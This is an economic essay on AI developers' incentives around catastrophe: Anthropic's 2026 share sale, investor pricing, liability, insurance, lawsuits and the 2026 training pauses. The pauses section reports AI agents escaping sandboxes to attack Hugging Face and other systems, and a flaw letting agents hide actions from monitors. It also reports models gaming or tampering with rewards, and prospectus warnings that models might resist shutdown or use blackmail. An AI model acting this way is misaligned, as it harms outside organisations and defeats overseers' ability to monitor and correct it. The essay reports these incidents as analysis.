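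A shelter would be of little use against a hostile superintelligence. An AI able to kill eight billion people could presumably also find anyone sheltering in New Zealand. Altman seems to agree. He told a Wall Street Journal event in October 2023 that none of his preparations would help if AGI went wrong.

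## Anthropic's share sale and the price of catastrophe

The price investors will pay for shares in an AI company is visible, unlike how much AI leaders fear the catastrophe they warn about. If investors paid less for shares in a developer that took bigger risks, the developer would have a financial reason to be careful before anything went wrong. Insurers could have the same effect by charging it higher premiums, and courts by making it pay for the danger it creates. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 is the best test so far of whether investors, insurers or courts give developers this incentive. The sale concerns both kinds of collapse, which affect a share price very differently.

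### The prospectus and the sale

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale. Of its 335 pages, 93 list risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic acknowledges that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warns that AI models might resist being shut down, or blackmail people to stay in operation. Because Anthropic uses its models to develop their successors, a model could pass on flaws to the next that are "difficult to detect or remediate".

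Companies usually list many risks in a prospectus, partly because investors can sue over a danger that the company left out. Anthropic's list is still long, at 93 pages. Mint reports that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, used 38 for its own share sale. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found only brief mentions of existential risk. He thought the company was playing down the danger because it wanted to sound as normal as possible.

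The warnings did not put buyers off. Anthropic had expected to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each, but it sold 980 million of them at $83, raising $81.3 billion, according to the reporter Andrew Moran. This was the largest initial share sale on record, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). The shares closed at just over $97 on 19 November, the first day of trading. WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* reports that the closing price valued the company at $1.75 trillion. That was about 50 times its revenue for the year to September, so the buyers were counting on profits many years away.

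### Why extinction hardly affects a share price

In September, the week Jacob Coxon left Anthropic warning that AI could kill everyone, Axios asked market analysts whether investors cared (*AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*). Naveen Sarma of the credit rating firm S&P answered "No", and said that the question of whether a company might end civilisation did not necessarily come up in his firm's meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger might help AI companies, because businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, was far more worried about an operational or security failure that cost a company money.

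An investor who took extinction seriously would have little reason to invest differently. If a share becomes worthless in an ordinary crash, its owner ends up poorer than if he had bought gold or government bonds. After human extinction, no investment would be of any use to him, and nobody would be left to pay out on a bet that the world would end. He therefore can't hedge against extinction by buying something that gains value when his other investments lose it, so it makes sense for him to choose the investments that will do best if he survives.

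Thezvi applies this to Anthropic's debt. A bond is normally safer than a share, because a company in trouble has to pay its lenders before its shareholders. But if AI kills everyone, thezvi writes, "the stock and the bond perform identically".

Peter Berezin, the chief strategist at BCA Research, gave similar advice about nuclear war after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. He put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war in the coming year at 10 per cent, and still told investors to "stay bullish on stocks". If the war came, every other asset would lose its value too.

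The economist Willem Buiter replied in Project Syndicate, accepting that nobody can hedge against the apocalypse and that it therefore makes sense to own assets that will gain if it doesn't come. But he objected that this doesn't help investors who don't know which assets those are, and suggested that stock markets might be in an "apocalypse-denial bubble". Berezin's advice is also weaker if a nuclear war leaves survivors, because it would matter a great deal to them whether they owned farmland or bank shares.

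An investor who reasons like Berezin can reward a company for taking risks. Suppose a developer's shares will be worth $1 each if all goes well, but there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that makes them worthless. The expected value of a share is 90 cents. If a faster schedule raised the chance of catastrophe to 15 per cent but made each share worth $1.20 if all went well, the expected value would rise to $1.02. Shareholders would benefit financially from the faster schedule as long as the chance of catastrophe stayed below 25 per cent.

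A catastrophe could also kill the shareholders. The faster schedule gives someone with 10,000 of these shares an extra $1,200 in expected value and an extra 5 per cent chance of dying. Hardly anyone would accept that if the decision were his. But if he sells his shares in protest, somebody else buys them and the company keeps to its schedule, so he runs the same risk without the profit. In the rule from the first section, his D is zero, so the danger to his life doesn't affect what he will pay for a share.

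Anthropic's plans involve a choice of this kind. As thezvi reads the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to have its AI improve itself, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. It also acknowledges that new models could arrive too quickly for it to test and safeguard them.

An article in The Japan Times recommends using financial markets to learn what people with "skin in the game" expect from AI. Markets are a good guide to whether investors expect economic growth but a poor guide to whether they expect extinction, because someone who considers extinction impossible and someone who considers it fairly likely might pay the same price for a share.

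Fear of extinction should affect interest rates more. It makes people less willing to save, so borrowers have to offer them a higher return. But higher rates would raise costs for every borrower, including families with mortgages, and the developer that caused the fear would pay only a small part of the total.

### A breakdown that investors would live through

An economic breakdown is different because investors would survive it and need money badly afterwards. So they will pay less for a share that would become worthless in one, and more for an asset that would keep its value.

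Let p be the chance of catastrophe, V the value of a share if all goes well, and m the worth of a dollar to the investor after the catastrophe, compared with a dollar in normal times. Suppose the share becomes worthless in a catastrophe, but a safe government bond still pays $1 to anyone left alive. The price of a share, measured in such bonds, is then

(1 − p) × V / ((1 − p) + p × m)

After extinction, m is zero because a dollar has no value when no one is alive to spend it. The table shows the share price under the example's two schedules.

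| Type of catastrophe | Worth of a dollar afterwards (m) | Price on the slower schedule | Price on the faster schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | $1.00 | $1.20 |
| Mild breakdown | 1 | $0.90 | $1.02 |
| Serious breakdown | 3 | $0.75 | $0.78 |
| Severe breakdown | 10 | $0.47 | $0.43 |

Investors penalise the faster schedule only if a dollar would be worth more than about 4.6 times as much to them after the breakdown. They reward it most when the catastrophe would be extinction.

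So investors could restrain a developer that endangered the economy if they saw the danger. People who bought mortgage bonds before 2008 did not see the danger those bonds posed. But investors watch AI's economic prospects closely. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the main American share indexes fell to seven-month lows on worries about the outlook for AI, according to Stan. The month before, Senator Elizabeth Warren had warned Dario Amodei in a letter that the share sale itself could bring risk into the financial system.

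People who own a little of every company have the most reason to object. Suppose an investor has $5,000 in an AI developer and $95,000 in other companies. A faster schedule would raise the developer's value by 5 per cent, which gains him $250. It would also add 1 percentage point to the chance of a breakdown that halves the value of his other shares, an expected loss of $475. He should want the developer to slow down. He is like Olson's lasting ruler, whose income depends on the whole province.

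Such investors can't outvote Anthropic's seven founders on most matters, because the founders jointly control a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

Each Anthropic founder has more than 240 million ordinary shares, including some options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the first day's closing price, these were worth over $23 billion, or about 1.3 per cent of the company. The founders have pledged 80 per cent of their shares to charity, The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports. That would leave each of them with more than $4 billion, so the pledge probably weakens their financial incentive to raise the share price but doesn't remove it.

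### Harm that a company cannot pay for

Limited liability, which protects Anthropic's shareholders, is useful because few people would invest in a company run by strangers if they could lose their homes over its debts. But it also means that when a company causes an accident it can't fully pay for, the victims bear the rest of the loss.

Anthropic had about 18 billion shares at the end of its first day of trading. A disaster that did $10 trillion of damage would cost the world about $550 per share. If shareholders had to pay for the damage in proportion to their holdings, a one-percentage-point increase in the probability of such a disaster would lower the expected value of a share by about $5.50. With limited liability, a shareholder can lose only the $97 the share is worth, so the same increase lowers the expected value by about $1.

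A court can't make the company itself pay more than it has. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment-proof problem": someone who could cause more harm than he can pay for takes too little care. Suppose a developer with assets of $1 trillion could spend $20 billion on precautions that would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 1 percentage point. The precautions would save society $100 billion on average. They would save the developer only $10 billion, because it could never pay more than $1 trillion. That is less than the precautions cost, so the developer doesn't take them.

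Anthropic can pay for ordinary accidents. At the end of June 2026 it had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, and the share sale added $81.3 billion. But it had also committed to pay roughly $500 billion for computing over the coming years, by the L.A. Times' count. If a disaster bankrupted it, its suppliers would compete with the victims for whatever money was left.

### What insurers will cover

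Insurance can make a company pay for danger in advance. An insurer that understands the risk, such as the mutual insurer of America's nuclear plants, can charge careless customers more. If a loss would ruin a single company, insurance can also spread it across many policyholders.

Anthropic told investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity or expertise to insure against a catastrophe caused by AI. It also said it might be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

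Insurers can cover houses against fire because the houses seldom all burn at once, and because they can estimate from past fires how many will burn. A fault in a widely used AI model could hurt thousands of customers on the same day, and insurers have few past claims to go by.

In 2025, insurers were already refusing to give OpenAI and Anthropic comprehensive cover for AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which cites the *Financial Times*. OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of cover and was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits instead. Anthropic was already using its own funds towards a $1.5 billion settlement.

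A developer that pays for its own accidents has a reason to prevent them, perhaps a stronger one than a developer with generous insurance has. But the money it sets aside cannot fully cover harm larger than the company's assets. Shavell's argument also implies that a developer has little reason to insure against such harm, because it would be paying premiums to cover damage that no court could make it pay for.

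Insurers have begun to write broad exclusions for AI into their policies, while some sell separate cover for it. The National Law Review compares this with insurance against hacking. Ordinary policies once covered hacking without mentioning it, then insurers excluded it and a specialised market developed. The same could happen with AI. An insurer that had to pay the first billion dollars of a developer's losses would have good reason to inspect the developer's safety work, but much less reason to care whether an accident cost $10 billion or $10 trillion, because its own loss would be the same.

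### Damages before a catastrophe

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts should make developers pay for the risk of catastrophe while they still can. If an AI system caused a small accident that could easily have been much worse, the developer would pay for the damage, plus punitive damages for the larger disaster it had risked. Courts usually award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would not require either.

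Suppose a careless way of testing AI agents has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $10 million accident and a one in a million chance of causing a $100 trillion catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe costs society an average of $100 million each time someone uses the method, and no court could collect the money after a catastrophe. A court could instead charge for that risk when the small accident happens. Because the accident happens only one time in a hundred, the court would have to charge $10 billion to make a developer considering the method expect to pay the full $100 million. A company of Anthropic's size could pay the $10 billion.

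Weil's proposal is meant for incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI has called a "warning shot". But a jury would have to decide whether the chance of something far worse had been one in a million or one in a thousand, and AI experts disagree by more than that. The punitive damages in the example are also a thousand times the actual damage. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten times the damage or more would be constitutional, so the proposal might need new law.

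The prospect of a $10 billion bill would also tempt a developer to hide small accidents. The proposal works only for dangers that cause small accidents first. A court would have no earlier accident to punish if an AI system behaved well until it was powerful enough to seize control.

### The lawsuit

Four American advocacy groups have taken a more direct approach by asking a court to act before a catastrophe. On 12 November 2026, a week before Anthropic's shares began trading, they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* lists the groups as the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund.

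The plaintiffs want the court to bar each company from developing or deploying any AI system more capable than its current best. They rely on a Californian law against unfair competition, which they say the companies break by endangering the public and interfering with other people's computers. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that they also cite a Californian law that prevents a developer from defending itself by arguing that the AI acted on its own.

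Much of their evidence comes from the companies, including Altman's remark about the end of the world and Amodei's 25 per cent estimate. The complaint also cites what Anthropic told investors about insurance. Disclosing a risk helps protect a company from its shareholders, but this disclosure also gave Anthropic's opponents something to quote.

A court order would avoid the judgment-proof problem, because a company can obey an order to stop whether or not it could pay for a disaster. It would also bind five rivals at once, so none would fall behind the other four by stopping. Developers elsewhere, including those in China, could continue.

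The groups face serious obstacles. A judge would have to decide what makes one AI system more capable than another, and whether a law about business practices can halt an industry's research because of what that research might do. The groups say they have already been harmed because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the effects of AI, according to National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants*. Six days after they sued, Anthropic got more for its shares than it had hoped, so investors do not seem to have expected the groups to win soon.

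State governments have brought narrower cases against OpenAI. In September 2026 Florida asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that eight states sued in October over claims that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless the company can ensure that the AI follows human values. The eight states allege specific injuries, which courts are used to judging.

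### A company that may put safety before profit

Anthropic's legal form allows it to give up profit for safety. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that Delaware created in 2013. Its directors have to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

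Anthropic warned in its prospectus that this purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities even if its shares lost value as a result, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the company's legal form. If any did, the shares still sold above the expected price.

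The law gives directors a lot of freedom in how they strike this balance. A public benefit corporation must report on its progress at least every two years but needs no independent audit, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*. Anthropic's directors are protected from liability if they have informed themselves, have no personal stake in a decision and have considered all three interests. Shareholders who together hold 2 per cent of the shares, or $2 million worth, can sue if the board neglects the public benefit. The public cannot sue on that ground, although it would suffer most of the harm.

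OpenAI's rules are stricter on this point. Its certificate of incorporation requires the board to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' interests, when making decisions about safety and security.

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect and remove most of its directors. This protects the directors from investors who want faster growth. But thezvi says the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. These arrangements would let a determined board put safety first, but they don't require a board to do so.

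### Whether safety pays

A smaller accident would hurt Anthropic financially even if nobody sued. In its prospectus, Anthropic wrote that a serious accident involving "any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. It also warned that rivals might not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators also worried that one company's accident could hurt them all, which gave them a reason to supervise one another.

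If an accident took 10 per cent off Anthropic's value, its shareholders would lose about $175 billion, far more than the $10 billion of punitive damages in the example. Malek cited CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty software update in 2024 crashed computers around the world and wiped out a good part of its market value. He thought an accident like that was a more realistic danger to investors than the end of humanity.

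But some accidents seem to cost AI companies little. Investors still bought Anthropic's shares eagerly four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They may have seen the break-in as OpenAI's problem, or thought the damage too small to matter.

Anthropic's leaders say that customers will reward a careful company. In 2025 Dario Amodei told *Fortune* that businesses want AI models that are easy to control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). His sister Daniela, the company's president, told business students at Stanford in May 2026 that "it's actually really good for business to be safe", according to The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026). She added that it was uncomfortable to make customers wait for a new model while the company dealt with its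 risks.

Anthropic had a powerful chatbot ready in the summer of 2022 but held it back for more safety testing. About three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and the race that Amodei had hoped to avoid began anyway. Yet Anthropic became one of the most valuable companies in the world, partly by marketing itself to businesses as the responsible choice. Amodei also hoped to start a "race to the top", in which rivals would copy Anthropic's precautions, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did later publish similar safety policies.

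Safety sells when customers notice it. A bank will pay more for an AI agent that doesn't delete records or leak client data, because the bank gets the benefit. If the same developer lowers the risk of human extinction, the bank benefits no more than a competitor that bought a cheaper, more dangerous product. A customer who pays extra to lower that risk shares the benefit with eight billion people, so few businesses will pay much for it.

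## The pauses of 2026

Customers and investors give AI developers little reason to lower the risk of human extinction, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their most advanced work in 2026. Most of the pauses followed incidents in which the companies' AI agents reached the open internet during tests or training, and in some cases attacked other organisations' computers. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But more capable agents that behaved the same way could cause an economic breakdown or permanently escape human control, so the pauses are relevant to both kinds of collapse.

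### What OpenAI stopped

In July OpenAI was testing how well a group of its agents could hack. The agents escaped from their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet, and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each type of work before resuming it.

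OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for succeeding. The largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

By then OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On 7 August it decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. It paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, but said it would release the model eventually. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had publicly slowed a model for this reason before. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had these abilities, judged its safeguards good enough, and said it would release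 the model soon.

The next incident came less than three weeks later. An agent in training, which should have had no internet access, used a configuration error to reach another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

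During those days, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. It had kept a few connections open for purposes such as logging, and the agents gained some internet access through flaws in almost all of them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and decided to train its frontier models without any internet access.

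Two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had also found flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

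In late September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Four weeks earlier OpenAI had called the previous version of Astra its most aligned model to date. In tests based on the Hugging Face break-in, that version had never tried to attack off-limits systems, while an older model had tried 56 per cent of the time. The improvement apparently didn't carry over to GPT-6.1 Astra.

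OpenAI has not given a total cost for any of this. It wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it covers. Experts told Fortune (2026) that investigating the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million in computing.

OpenAI used more than 100,000 processors to train Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If that many sat idle during a two-week pause, at $3 an hour each, the loss would be roughly $100 million. The real loss may have been much smaller, because OpenAI could use the machines for other work. The time it lost to its rivals probably mattered more.

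### What Anthropic stopped

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during outside tests. A few days later the UK's AI Security Institute reported that another model, Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test.

Anthropic responded by suspending outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own hacking tests. For several weeks it also paused reinforcement learning in the training environments (sets of practice tasks) it considered riskier. By 31 August both kinds of test and most of the training had resumed, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), though some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring. Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second of the leading developers to reveal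 such a pause, two weeks after OpenAI.

Anthropic disclosed in the same post that it had interrupted its work before any of these incidents. In February it threw away three days of training on a model that had learned to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, because it was producing them faster than it could check them, and found problems in more than 10 per cent of those in use. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer.

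The longest delay began in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy.

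Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety work, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). Dozens had already moved. Anthropic had also fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It kept selling its existing products and continued smaller research projects, which Amodei expected to make up for some, but not most, of the lost time.

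In early December 2026, then, OpenAI was training its frontier models again, while Anthropic had yet to start on its next one.

| Company | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to training environments | About a month from April |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
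| Anthropic | Reinforcement learning in riskier environments | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

### Why they stopped

Several of these pauses would have made sense to a company that cared only about its product. In one test, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own rewards. Few businesses would want such a model, so a developer that finds flaws in its training has a commercial reason to stop and repair them. The February and April interruptions fit this explanation best, since Anthropic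 had no public scandal to respond to.

Public statements by Amodei and Altman provide some evidence that they feared a wider catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his first essay on the subject, published in September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and that the danger would keep growing as AI became more powerful. Altman explained OpenAI's August pause in similar terms. SmarterX reported that he wrote on X that the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

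These are the companies' own accounts of their motives, and what ended each pause helps to test them. A company that stops to repair a fault will start again once the fault is repaired, as OpenAI did in September after closing the routes to the internet. A company that fears what its next model might do should also want evidence about the model's behaviour, however secure the building is. OpenAI said in August that it was holding back its largest run partly to gather such evidence, and it restarted the run ten days later.

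Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence that fear of catastrophe motivated a pause. The company had no incident to deal with, and the model it postponed did not yet exist and so could not have misbehaved. Anthropic may also have had a commercial reason, which was to protect the weights of its next model, its most valuable product, from theft.

The legal motive is harder to judge. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and some of them might sue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told the White House in advance that it would delay Astra. This may have been partly an attempt to show that it didn't need regulating. But OpenAI's first pauses came before Florida and the advocacy groups asked courts to restrict its training.

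Anthropic does not seem to be trying to avoid regulation, since Amodei asked in November for a law that would let regulators block the training or release of a dangerous model. He also wanted companies that obeyed the law to remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that his proposal would exempt smaller developers, so it would spare them the compliance costs that sometimes lead large companies to welcome regulation.

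Reputation matters to both companies, and Amodei describes using it to influence rivals. When a recruit says he joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks him to tell the companies he turned down. Amodei writes that once a few recruits have done so, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety work, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care.

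A pause can also help sell a product. OpenAI described its delays and new safeguards two days before it released Astra, in a post that also presented the model as a large advance.

### Dangers that a company can remove alone

All of these motives work better against some dangers than others. Suppose a developer's own agents have a 2 per cent chance of causing an accident that would cost it $100 billion. A two-week pause would cost $200 million and halve that chance, whatever the company's rivals did. In the rule from the first section, D is 1 percentage point and V is $100 billion, so the pause is worth $1 billion and the company should take it.

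If the danger is that some company will build a superintelligence that nobody can control, two weeks of repairs at one developer hardly reduce it. If the developer stopped for several years, it would remove its own contribution to the danger, but its rivals would continue and might copy what it had already learned. The developer would give up far more for a much smaller or more doubtful reduction in risk.

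The pauses with a known end date lasted days or weeks, and most dealt with dangers of the first kind. Companies can repair their own sandboxes without anyone else's agreement.

### Slowing down if others do

Anthropic promised in its earlier safety policy to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the world could end up less safe. *Semafor* reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead.

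Anthropic uses the same reasoning to justify building AI at all, and any developer can use it to excuse itself. Each company also decides for itself whether its lead is significant.

In the summer, many Anthropic employees, including some senior leaders, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling for greater coordination. In an August post, Anthropic distinguished between pacing within a company, which means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict, and pacing across the field, which means agreeing on ways to prevent a race to the bottom. It said it had already begun pacing within the company. For pacing across the field, it wanted a lawful mechanism that outsiders could verify, adopted "as soon as possible".

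In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, to check whether the developer kept its promises. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where competition law prevented this. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did.

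Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he said that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. If other companies agreed to slow down without Meta, it would be free to catch up with them.

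On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The companies signed voluntarily, nobody can enforce the accord in court, and it doesn't require them to slow down.

The promise to admit outside evaluators has had mixed results. Anthropic has begun working with them, but thezvi writes that developers are not giving them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. America's nuclear operators did not compete with one another, so they had less to keep secret from each other.

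On 30 November both companies asked again for common rules. Amodei wanted a law because one company that ignored a voluntary standard could endanger everybody. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a limit on how much more intelligent than people AI may become. The limit could rise as safety methods improved. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they gave human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it.

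One of Amodei's proposals shows how much a company's restraint can depend on its rivals. To prevent AI from building its own successors without people, he suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before anyone may use a much more capable new model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period of 14 days as an experiment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

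So Anthropic will wait alone for less than a quarter as long as it would accept if everyone had to wait. That is reasonable for a company in a stag hunt, but it also suggests how much of the restraint Anthropic considers necessary would be missing without a law.

### What six weeks can buy

Amodei thinks it made little sense to slow AI down in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling more dangerous ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can now study these behaviours. He wrote in September that if slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two before AI became critically powerful, they could use the time to greatly reduce the danger.

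Anthropic's six-week pretraining pause is less than an eighth of the shorter of those periods. OpenAI's summer pause in reinforcement learning and its September pause add up to 25 days. The companies can hardly have gained the time that Amodei wants, although the people they moved to safety work may help more than the number of days suggests. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) likewise wrote that it was wrong to treat Anthropic's action as just a delay.

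In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is right about the size of the loss, since a developer with a three-month lead would lose about half of it by stopping for six weeks. If it stopped for a year and its rivals didn't, it would end up nine months behind.

A company can accept a short pause much more easily than a long one. If it stops for a few weeks, it can still sell the best model, or one close to it. After a year it would have trouble keeping its customers and staff, and investors might refuse to pay for its computing.

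The companies kept releasing models between their pauses. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run. Brockman ended a briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei called for slower progress. Google announced its next frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, while OpenAI's training was still stopped.

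These releases don't prove the companies were insincere. Astra was safer than its predecessor in OpenAI's own tests, and Amodei wrote in September that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. A company may also need the income from one model to pay for safety work on the next. But customers and competitors would probably not have noticed the pauses from the models on sale alone.

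Anthropic postponed its next model although no agreement, accident or requirement in its February policy forced it to. People who expected that no leading developer would ever slow down alone were therefore too pessimistic. The record is more consistent with the weaker claim that no leading developer will slow down alone for long enough to lose its place, which none has yet tried to do.

### As long as is necessary

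Anthropic made its strongest promise on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. Amodei said it would pace the training and deployment of its AI, taking "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the AI was safe and would stay under human control. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", Hindustan Times reported.

Eleven days later he announced the delay to pretraining. The delay is consistent with the promise but is a weak test of it, because Anthropic chose the length and may have decided on it before the shares were listed. The company had also just raised more than $80 billion, so it could easily afford to wait. Amodei describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments and has not promised to keep them permanently.

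January will be a harder test. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if its security has not improved enough. If its engineers say they need another three months and OpenAI has just released a better model, Anthropic would lose customers by keeping that promise, and its new shareholders would have to accept a lower share price.

Amodei promised that Anthropic would wait until it was confident but did not say what would justify that confidence, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company had kept its word. Anthropic's checks have been wrong before. In a later report on the summer's incidents, it admitted that its audits before release had not revealed such severe misalignment. It has since added tests for the behaviour it missed.

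Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects the company to find this out, or to stop if it did. An evaluator with full access to Anthropic's work could at least warn the public if the company resumed training against its own engineers' advice.
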